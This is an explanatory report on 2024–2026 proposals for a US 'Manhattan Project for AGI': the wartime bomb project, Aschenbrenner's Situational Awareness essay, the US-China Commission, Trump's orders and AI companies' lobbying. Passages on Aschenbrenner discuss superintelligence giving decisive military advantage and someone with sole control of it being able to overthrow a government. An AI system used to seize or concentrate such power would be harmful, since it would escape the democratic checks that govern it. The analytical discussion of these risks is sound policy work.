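# Manhattan Project Proposals for AGI in Washington, 2024–2025

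## What a Manhattan Project for AGI would be

A Manhattan Project for AGI is a proposed programme in which the US government would fund, direct or control the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The name comes from the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. Between June 2024 and November 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, allies of Donald Trump, a commission that advises Congress and finally Trump himself, as president, made the comparison, but they meant different programmes. For example, the commission wanted federal contracts for AI companies, while Trump's order concerns the use of AI in scientific research.

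AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond used a forecasting site's distinction between "weak" and "strong" AGI. Weak AGI is a single system that can compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, while strong AGI also has robotic abilities that match or surpass most people's. The commission set a higher standard, describing systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at everything.

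Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many people who expect it think it will follow soon after AGI, because an AI that can do an AI researcher's job can also work on its own successor. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, describes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of this argument. The comparison with the atomic bomb depends mostly on superintelligence. An AI that does office work as well as a graduate would be worth a great deal of money, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage.

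### The wartime project

American work on the bomb started as a modest research effort. In his short history *The Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein puts US government spending on nuclear fission at around $15 million for the whole of 1939 to 1941. In 1944 the Army spent that much every six days. In between, President Franklin D. Roosevelt had approved a full programme to produce bombs, and the Army Corps of Engineers had taken it over. The Corps ran it through a new unit, named the Manhattan Engineer District because its first offices were in New York.

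The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Aschenbrenner instead cites the project's share of gross domestic product (GDP), which reached 0.4% in the peak year. The same share today would be roughly $100 billion for a single year, according to The New Atlantis. In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. The final cost was five times as much, according to Wellerstein (2013) in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*.

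Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked in June 1944 at 125,310 people. Many more took part over the course of the project because turnover was high. At the Hanford construction site in Washington State, a fifth of the workers left in an average month. Using the Army's personnel records, Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. He estimates that half a million people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war, or about one American in 250. The operation that the government revealed in August 1945 was comparable in plant and payroll to the US car industry, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

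Most of these people built or ran factories. The plants at Hanford and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which made the plutonium and enriched uranium, took about 80% of the money. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, took about 4%. Industrial firms operated the big plants (DuPont at Hanford, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman at Oak Ridge), but the Army officer in charge, Brigadier General Leslie Groves, set their timetable. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), describes a meeting in January 1943 about a plant for separating uranium. While engineers were still changing the design of the plant's tanks, Groves told the contractors that he wanted the first 96 running by 1 July. To save time, he and his advisers also pushed several unproven processes towards full-scale production without building pilot plants first.

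Groves needed steel, copper and machine tools that every other war programme wanted too. The government shared these out with priority ratings, which determined whose order a supplier had to fill first. The *Manhattan District History* (1947) explains that officials kept the project's general rating level with other war construction so that nobody would wonder what it was. The rating was AA-3 in July 1942, AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 only in July 1944. But from September 1942 the District could get first claim on materials by putting an AAA rating on individual orders when it could justify doing so.

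Secrecy also shaped nearly everything else. The vast majority of workers did not know what they were making. One Oak Ridge employee quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* asked at his job interview what the work was and was told only that it was secret. Congress knew little more. The War Department discouraged members from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it something close to a blank cheque. Gosling regards the secrecy as a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions without the usual politics. Wellerstein criticises it for hiding the cost overruns and the project's change of purpose, from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for use on Japanese cities. The secrecy also did not work especially well, since Soviet spies got deep inside the project.

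Fear of a German bomb had started the Manhattan Project. In early 1942, the German army reviewed the question and decided against a major weapons effort. The Americans kept racing Germany for most of the war because the Allies did not learn of this decision until an intelligence mission in 1944.

The Manhattan Project had a single product throughout, the atomic bomb. The Congressional Research Service stresses this point in comparing it with federal energy research, which has had to pursue cheap, clean and secure energy together and then sell the results to private buyers. Groves had only one customer, the government. A test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 showed that the bomb worked.

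### Five demands in one phrase

A person who calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI may be asking for public money, priority access to supplies, central control, secrecy, or a race against a named rival. The wartime project combined all five. A government could adopt any one of them without the rest, and an argument for one often doesn't support another.

The government had to pay for the Manhattan Project because no company in 1942 was going to build a plutonium plant for its own customers. AI companies, by contrast, were already raising enormous sums when these proposals appeared. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms committed $500 billion over four years to data centres under the name Stargate. The New Atlantis puts this spending at about 0.4% of GDP per year. Public money might still speed up development or give the government some influence, but the case for it has to be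 different from the wartime one.

Priority in supply is separate from funding, because a company with plenty of cash can still wait years for equipment. Of the demands in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), priority comes most directly from the wartime model. Alongside multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, the Commission wanted a "DX rating" for items the AI industry needs. DX is the higher of two priority ratings for US defence orders, and suppliers must serve DX-rated orders ahead of all others.

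The proposals differ most on central control, partly because people remember the original project differently. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme "were all contracts with industry". He expected an AGI programme to use contracts too, with the executive branch working out the details. Companies did do much of the work on the Manhattan Project, but Groves decided what they would build and by when. Nothing in the Commission's recommendation would give an official that kind of authority over OpenAI or Google.

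Aschenbrenner's idea was closer to Groves's version. In *The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compared AI researchers with the physicists who tried to warn governments about fission. He expected officials to come round, as they had then, once the evidence became too strong to dismiss. A prediction-market question, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, quotes his forecast that a core team of "a few hundred researchers" would then move to a secure location. He was both predicting such a programme and calling for one, and it is easy to lose track of which he is doing.

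That forecast already includes secrecy, but the government could also impose strict security on private laboratories without funding or running them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of research into how to set up and secure a national project, starts from a concern with security. It argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI laboratory. The wartime record shows that a government can hide a programme from its own legislature and most of its workers, but also that a determined foreign intelligence service can still get in.

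China takes Germany's place as the rival in most of these proposals. The exception is Trump's November 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which refers to a "race for global technology dominance" without naming an opponent.

Critics ask why the model isn't Apollo, which, like the Manhattan Project, had a rival, a single goal and a peak cost of 0.4% of GDP. But Congress knew what it was funding with Apollo, and the result was a Moon landing rather than the destruction of two cities. Wellerstein considers Apollo the tamer model but adds that many Americans at the time saw it as extravagant propaganda.

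Both comparisons are difficult to apply because AGI may not be a single product. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that AGI may be "intelligence on tap", an input that companies would combine with their own tools and knowledge in thousands of production processes to make many different things. If so, there may be no moment like the desert test when the programme has clearly succeeded. A government that wanted to keep the technology from a rival would also have to work out which part the rival could not easily copy. The bomb is a reasonable comparison if superintelligence arrives suddenly and in one place. If AI improves in many companies at once and spreads through ordinary products, electricity might be a better one.

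### Who asked for what

People were calling for new Manhattan Projects long before the AGI proposals. In 2013 Wellerstein was seeing another call almost every week, for causes including cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements. He noted the irony that the original project's security staff would have visited anyone who publicly called for it.

The first prominent calls for a Manhattan Project for AI were about safety. In May 2023, Hammond published an essay in Politico calling for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) followed within days. It proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would bring top researchers together with the urgency of the original, but to make AI safe instead of to build a weapon. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice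 Versa*, observed in October 2024 that many people were asking whether the government needed such a project either to advance AI or to keep it within guardrails.

The proposals in the table below date from June 2024 onwards, and all of them are on the side of advancing AI.

| Date | Author or document | Which of the five demands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, *The Project* | Central control and secrecy above all, in a race with China | A forecast for 2027 or 2028, so still open in December 2026 |
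| July 2024 | Allies of Donald Trump, draft executive order | Public effort on several "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, with no single AGI programme | Trump did not sign it as drafted |
| November 2024 | The Commission, report to Congress | Public money and priority over supplies, in a race with China; control left to the executive branch | No specific bill by February 2025, when Axios interviewed two commissioners |
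| 2025 | *America's Superintelligence Project* | Secrecy, chiefly against Chinese espionage, within a national project | Advice, which no agency has to follow |
| November 2025 | Donald Trump, Genesis Mission order | Central control of a government platform for AI in science; money only as Congress provides it; a race with no named rival | Signed on 24 November 2025, with the Department of Energy in charge |

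Only the Commission asked for priority access to supplies, and only Aschenbrenner expected the leading researchers to move to a guarded site. A member of Congress could vote for the Commission's contracts and oppose everything in Aschenbrenner's chapter without contradiction. Of these proposals, only Trump's order has legal force. It directs the Department of Energy to work on scientific data, supercomputers and automated laboratories, and does not use the term AGI.

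## Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and its forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. In the 165-page essay, he predicts that the US government will have its own AGI project, which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028. His argument runs from cheaper computing through superintelligence to military power and espionage, and most of the later steps fail if an earlier one does.

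### The author and his fund

Fortune (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner, the German-born son of two doctors, enrolled at Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people.

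OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking internal information. He says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment. He thinks the real reason was a memo in which he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Weak security at AI companies is one of his main arguments in the essay for government control, and he writes about it partly from first-hand experience.

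Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essay. It bought shares in companies likely to gain from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. In *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, his announcement of the essay series, he also used an investor's language: "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, it later reached $45 billion, but with heavy borrowing. When chip shares fell in July 2026, the fund lost 67% in a month and had to sell most of its public holdings below market price. About $10 billion remained, including a stake in Anthropic.

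Aschenbrenner's fund has given him a financial interest in other people sharing his view of AI. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, though he presumably made the investments because he believed them. The fund's results are poor evidence about whether The Project will happen, since chip shares can rise or fall whether or not the government takes charge of AGI.

### From computing power to superintelligence

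Aschenbrenner's argument starts with an extrapolation. In Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with a preschooler and its GPT-4, from 2023, with a smart high-school student, though he grants that the comparison is highly imperfect. To explain the improvement, he cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computing to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2. He estimates that better algorithms, which get the same performance out of less computing, contributed another factor of 10 to 100. He multiplies the two factors and calls the result "effective compute".

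Computing and algorithms had each been improving by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. Four more years at that rate, to the end of 2027, would improve each by a factor of 100, or 10,000 combined. Aschenbrenner's headline figure is 100,000, which would require something more, such as a training cluster costing over $100 billion instead of tens of billions. He thought that was plausible too.

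He also expected gains from "unhobbling," his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. These changes would make a chatbot more like a remote employee. Combining these gains with the others, he found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

The compute trend is the best-documented part of Aschenbrenner's argument. How much ability a given amount of compute will produce is much more a matter of judgement, and he acknowledged one serious obstacle, that AI companies were running out of text to train on. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public archive of the web came to about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Training on the same text again helps only up to a point. He expected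 the companies to find a way round this, but he based that on unpublished research and the confidence of insiders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner describes the next step, in which automated AI research turns AGI into superintelligence. He estimates that AI companies could run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers day and night, and soon at many times human speed. At the existing pace, human researchers would need ten years to make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient. He thinks the automated ones could do it in a year or less. He considers this estimate cautious because it assumes that about a million times as much research effort would speed up progress only tenfold.

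AI research also needs experiments, which require chips, and adding researchers would not add chips. Aschenbrenner thinks this is probably the most important bottleneck, but he argues that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of each chip by choosing better experiments and making fewer mistakes. He cites conversations with colleagues, who agreed that avoiding trivial bugs and running only the most informative experiments could save a factor of three to ten. I think that is only an educated guess. His friend James Bradbury gave him a good reason to doubt it, which is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies.

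 Aschenbrenner calls this perhaps the most compelling form of the objection.

Partial automation would also limit the acceleration, because if AI does 70% of a researcher's job, the remaining 30% soon sets the pace. Aschenbrenner allows a couple of years for this and still forecasts superintelligence by the end of the decade. By August 2026, companies were organising themselves around the idea of automating AI research. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had left the start-up she co-founded to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI, and that another start-up had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose. Aschenbrenner was right about what the companies would attempt, but his forecast of a tenfold acceleration is a much stronger claim.

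### From superintelligence to national security

In "The Free World Must Prevail," section IIId of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage superintelligence could provide. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might give as large an advantage as the coalition had.

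But the coalition won with weapons it had already built and troops who knew how to use them. Even a brilliant design for a missile interceptor is no use until a factory has built the interceptor. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build the factories, and that some attacks, such as hacking, don't need a factory. Hacking is the more convincing example because a government could use it within days of getting the model.

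Aschenbrenner also thinks a country with superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, for instance by locating its submarines or sending in swarms of mouse-sized drones. This is one of the most speculative claims in the series, and an important one, because a country with a working nuclear deterrent can come second in AI without being at the winner's mercy.

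Aschenbrenner saw China as the United States' rival. He thought it could catch up by stealing American algorithms and building power plants faster than the United States, although he doubted that its leaders had yet grasped the importance of AGI.

The security chapter of Situational Awareness explains why Aschenbrenner thought theft from AI companies would be easy. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Google DeepMind, which he considered perhaps the most secure of the AI companies, rated its own security at level 0 on its scale of 0 to 4. He was even more worried about algorithmic secrets, which thousands of employees knew and could pass on in conversation. He estimated that these secrets were worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power.

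Aschenbrenner's security proposals include data centres with no outside connections, guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would be constantly monitored. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal an AGI model if that were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the odds below 10%. Aschenbrenner concludes that security alone is almost enough to make such a project necessary.

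As evidence of actual theft from an AI company, Aschenbrenner cites the arrest of a Chinese national for stealing AI code from Google. The case shows that espionage is a real problem, but not how much China had already taken. Even if companies cannot keep out Chinese intelligence by themselves, the government could help them with security and let them run their own research.

### What The Project would look like

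In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that AI researchers might end up working for the military, but that he expects "a more suave orchestration". He compares it to the Department of Defense's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons for it. For example, AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture. The companies would agree "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) to merge their efforts. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on a forum for the effective altruism movement, puts his forecast more bluntly, saying he predicts that the government will "nationalise" AGI research.

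Congress would pay for much of this, spending trillions of dollars on chips and power. Allies would join under something like the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner wants Britain for DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

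Aschenbrenner says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, but that working at an AI company changed his mind about this one. One reason he gives is that a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and the company's staff could not prevent this because AI would already be doing most of their jobs.

Another reason is safety. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Tests on a new model are ambiguous, and a three-month delay would help settle whether it is safe, but a report arrives that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks competing companies would be tempted to carry on regardless and ordinary regulation would be too slow. He isn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but he is confident that start-ups would do worse.

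Aschenbrenner mostly trusts existing checks and balances: the Constitution, the courts, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He points out that the armed forces could seize power today, and that these institutions have long restrained them. He adds that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here", and that the Senate should perhaps confirm The Project's key officials. He gives little further detail and complains that hardly anyone has worked on the question.

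Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship weakens this answer. A general's refusal matters because an army needs many people to cooperate. In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner warns that a ruler with a robotic army would no longer need that cooperation. The same would be true of an American president. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* starts from a similar worry about concentrated power but tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion, that a single project would make things worse.

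### Forecast and recommendation

Aschenbrenner presents The Project as a prediction, writing that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive". He bases the prediction on how governments have behaved in earlier emergencies. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full programme began only in December 1941. In early 2020, officials played down Covid for weeks, and then Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects AI to follow the same course. He predicts that a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems, will change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027.

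These precedents are good evidence that the government can move slowly and then very fast, but much weaker evidence about what it will do once it moves. In the pandemic, for example, it paid drug companies to develop and supply vaccines but did not merge the companies.

The chapter also makes recommendations. Aschenbrenner calls The Project "the only sane" option and writes that "if the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better", because officials would need a couple of years to prepare. The advice to start early depends on the forecast, since someone who thinks the government could stay out has no reason to hurry it in. The advice could also help the forecast come true if enough officials believed it. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement complained to Fortune that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

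### Does AGI need a secret project?

In July 2024 Maxwell Tabarrok replied with *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. He accepts that investment will keep growing and will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but he denies that a government project must follow. He argues that electricity, steel and computing are also essential to war, and the US government mostly buys them like any other customer. It protects the B-2 bomber by guarding the blueprints and the specialist engineers, and doesn't need to keep electricity secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of their production.

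Tabarrok bases his case on the idea that AGI will be an input to thousands of products. He takes some of his evidence from Aschenbrenner's own essay. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself but 14% to 23% inside Devin, a software agent built around it. If models need that much additional software, an army could buy an ordinary commercial model and add its own secret data and tools afterward.

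The comparison with electricity leaves out the risk of theft. A spy could copy the files of a model that cost $100 billion to train, but could not steal a power grid this way. A government would therefore have reason to protect the model itself, even if it were only an ingredient. The Devin example may also soon be outdated, because a more capable model should need less help from the software around it.

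Still, the government would have to do much less to protect a model than to build one. It could demand strict security, early access and a veto over exports while companies continued to do the research and pay for it. So even if all the earlier steps in Aschenbrenner's argument are right, The Project might never happen.

### Readers in Washington

Within weeks of the essay's publication, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) drew ten takeaways from it for a general audience, but warned that it relied on "lots of speculation and projection". Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka praised it on social media. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits the essay with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, after years of discussion in Silicon Valley.

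There is less evidence about officials. Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around and that Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers, but it did not name any of them or describe a particular briefing. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, told the magazine he had sensed that "some general or national security person" would read the essay and decide to act, but he did not point to anyone who had done so.

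The US-China Commission recommended its own Manhattan Project-like programme five months after the essay came out. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken "what was already common wisdom" inside the leading AI companies and packaged it well, so the commissioners could have picked up the same ideas from other people. There is good evidence that he popularised the idea, but it is an inference that he changed a particular official decision.

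### The forecast and the events of 2026

The shock came roughly when Aschenbrenner had expected, and in one of the forms he had suggested. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the federal response to that announcement.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that it told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a company can give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before trusted partners receive it. An earlier version proposed 90 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes. The order explicitly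 rules out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further and issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company responded by switching off the models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

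OpenAI was more accommodating. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. The administration cleared the model for general release in early July.

Commentators with very different politics described the result similarly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, calls it licensing that is voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto preapproval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises it as arbitrary and after the fact. The result somewhat resembles the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner predicted, because companies cooperated with a request they could not comfortably refuse.

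The government controlled only the release of finished models, though. In June 2026 officials decided who could use a model that a company had already built, whereas Groves had told his contractors what to build and by when. None of these measures merged the companies, moved researchers to a guarded site or put an official in charge of training a model.

AI companies' relations with the Pentagon were also mixed. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems, which fits both Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Tabarrok's description of the government as a customer. Anthropic had been fighting the Department of Defense since February over the department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress cites this dispute as a reason not to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. If the dispute influenced the June ban, the ban is weaker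 evidence that officials had come to share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence.

The checks Aschenbrenner wanted were mostly missing. According to the Center, the administration acted without explicit authority from Congress. It reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it.

Whether Aschenbrenner's forecast is coming true depends on how broadly one reads it. He wrote that the national security state would get "very heavily involved" in "one form or another", and a government that can take a leading model off the market for more than two weeks arguably fits that description already. He also made a more specific prediction, of a merged effort with a few hundred researchers at a secure location. None of the federal measures reported by August 2026 amounted to that, though he had given it until 2028.

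## The Trump allies' draft order and the AI companies' appeals to Washington

In July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essay came out, two other groups were pressing for a national effort on AI. Allies of Donald Trump were drafting an executive order for a second Trump term. OpenAI, joined later by the data company Scale AI, wanted federal help with electricity, permits, contracts and exports. None of them asked the government to take over building AGI.

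### "Manhattan Projects" for the military

The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) made the draft order public in the week of the Republican convention. The order would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". It would also have set up "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

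The Post's account does not mention AGI. It also omits the projects' budget, what they would build and who would run them, so the wartime name seems to have stood mostly for urgency and public money. Under the draft, the industry would have led the bodies that evaluated its own models, nearly the reverse of the wartime arrangement, in which Groves supervised his contractors.

Employees of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft, according to an anonymous source. AFPI's spokeswoman said the document did not represent its official position and that the institute received thousands of policy ideas. Trump's campaign sent the Post a link to an old blog post saying that only announcements from Trump or his authorised staff were official. There is no good evidence that Trump had approved the draft, or even read it.

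The Post expected more military spending on AI to benefit Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI. All three already had Pentagon contracts and executives with ties to the Republican Party. Trump said on a podcast hosted by investors that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had explained to him how much energy AI would need for the United States to compete with China.

Trump repealed President Biden's AI order, which required safety testing of advanced models, in his first days in office, as the Republican platform had pledged. The idea of industry-led evaluation made less progress, since Trump's June 2026 order gave the testing of frontier models to national security agencies. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* praised that order and stressed that the tests were voluntary.

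### Altman's two futures

On 25 July 2024, the Post published an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, titled "Who will control the future of AI?" Losey (2024), in *The Future of AI*, reproduces much of it. Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits widely or authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench their power, and that there was "no third option." He thought the United States was ahead but could easily lose its lead.

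*Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) lists the four steps Altman proposed: better security against theft, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and international norms for AI. He suggested several models for the norms, including the nonprofit that manages internet addresses, which the US government set up in 1998 and which later became independent.

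A third option is that both sides have advanced AI and neither controls its future, much as both sides had the bomb in the Cold War. Altman's explanation of the American lead is more relevant to a national project. He credited a political system that had "empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs and academics" to innovate. If he was right, a government that took the research away from companies would give up the advantage it wanted to protect.

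### The "compute gap"

OpenAI's requests became more specific after it hired Chris Lehane, a veteran of the Clinton White House and Airbnb, to lead its policy work. On 13 November 2024, eight days after Trump won the election, Lehane spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), he proposes judging the contest with China by the "compute gap". He argues that chips, data and energy together produce compute, which allows a country to build and run AI.

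The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Lehane, however, said the United States was winning, though the trend worried him. He told the Brunswick Social Value Review (2025) that the American advantage was between six months and three years and that China was accelerating faster. That was a loose estimate, and in the CSIS talk he gave no figure for either country's compute.

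OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) later described an "Electron Gap", pointing out that China added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, equal to a third of the entire US system's capacity. Lehane had estimated that American AI would need about 50 gigawatts by 2030. That is modest beside China's addition, though China's new capacity also serves factories and homes, and electricity is little use for AI without advanced chips.

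In an infrastructure plan published on the day of Lehane's talk, OpenAI (2024) listed the Manhattan Project among America's "iconic infrastructure projects", alongside the interstate highways and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. That description is fair enough for Hanford and Oak Ridge, but it leaves out the project's secrecy and the fact that a general was in charge.

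The plan's most important financial proposal was "government backstops". The government would promise to buy energy from a new power project, making the project less risky for private lenders. Lehane suggested that the government could also commit to buying compute from data centres, since federal agencies needed computing anyway. The companies would own what they built. The plan describes this division of labour as "government setting goals and industry building to meet them".

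### Voluntary tests and priority for turbines

In January 2025 OpenAI turned to regulation with *AI in America*, which compares AI with the early car industry. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag, while American officials built roads. OpenAI wanted the federal government to support AI as those officials had supported cars. Under its proposal, companies that volunteered to work with national security agencies on testing their models would be exempt from state rules on the same risks.

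Two months later, OpenAI answered a White House request for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. In the reply, Lehane (2025) described the partnership as "purely voluntary" and complained of 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. He acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws. Companies would have a reason to stay in the partnership because only participants would be exempt from those laws. But he did not say what would happen if a company's model did badly in a test, so it is hard to know how much protection the public would get in place of the state rules.

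In its reply, OpenAI also asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put some orders ahead of others, so that data centres could get gas turbines, transformers and switchgear sooner. This was very close to Groves's priority ratings. The US-China Commission had asked for similar treatment the previous November, when it proposed a DX rating. OpenAI did not specify which of the Act's two ratings it wanted.

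OpenAI also proposed that the government pay for custom models trained on classified data, for tasks with no commercial market, such as classified nuclear work. This was the closest any of its papers came to proposing a government AI programme, but the government would still be a customer with unusual needs, as in Tabarrok's account of how armies buy technology.

### Scale AI's advertisement

Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies the data that other firms use to train AI. He grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory. On 21 January 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post with the message "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*).

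The advertisement directed readers to a letter in which Scale AI set out five steps. Wang wanted the US government to spend more on AI than China's government did and to divide the money differently. He said that about 90% of federal AI investment went to algorithms, including academic research, while leading technology companies put roughly 60% into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms. He also asked for cheap energy, "AI-ready" federal agencies by 2027, rules tailored to each sector, and a review of regulations affecting the AI workforce.

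Wang wanted the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop tests for advanced models. But he told Albergotti that safety was "not the number one goal" and that leadership was.

### Support without control

The table sets out the main requests in each document. Lehane's CSIS talk covered much the same ground as the infrastructure plan.

| Document | Power and permits | Money and contracts | Rules for AI companies | Exports |
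|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump allies' draft order, July 2024 | None reported | Several military "Manhattan Projects" | Review of existing regulations; industry-led evaluation | None reported |
| Altman's essay, July 2024 | Many more data centres and power plants | Public-private partnerships | International norms | Clearer controls |
| OpenAI's infrastructure plan, November 2024 | Faster permits, power lines, nuclear energy | Government promises to buy energy | None | Joint data centres with allies, with safeguards for the technology |
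| OpenAI's economic plan, January 2025 | Faster permits; federal spending on power lines | Purchase promises and credit support | Voluntary testing in return for exemption from state rules | Models for allies, limits for adversaries |
| Scale AI's letter, January 2025 | A plan for the world's cheapest electricity | More federal spending on compute and data | Rules by sector; federal testing standards | None |
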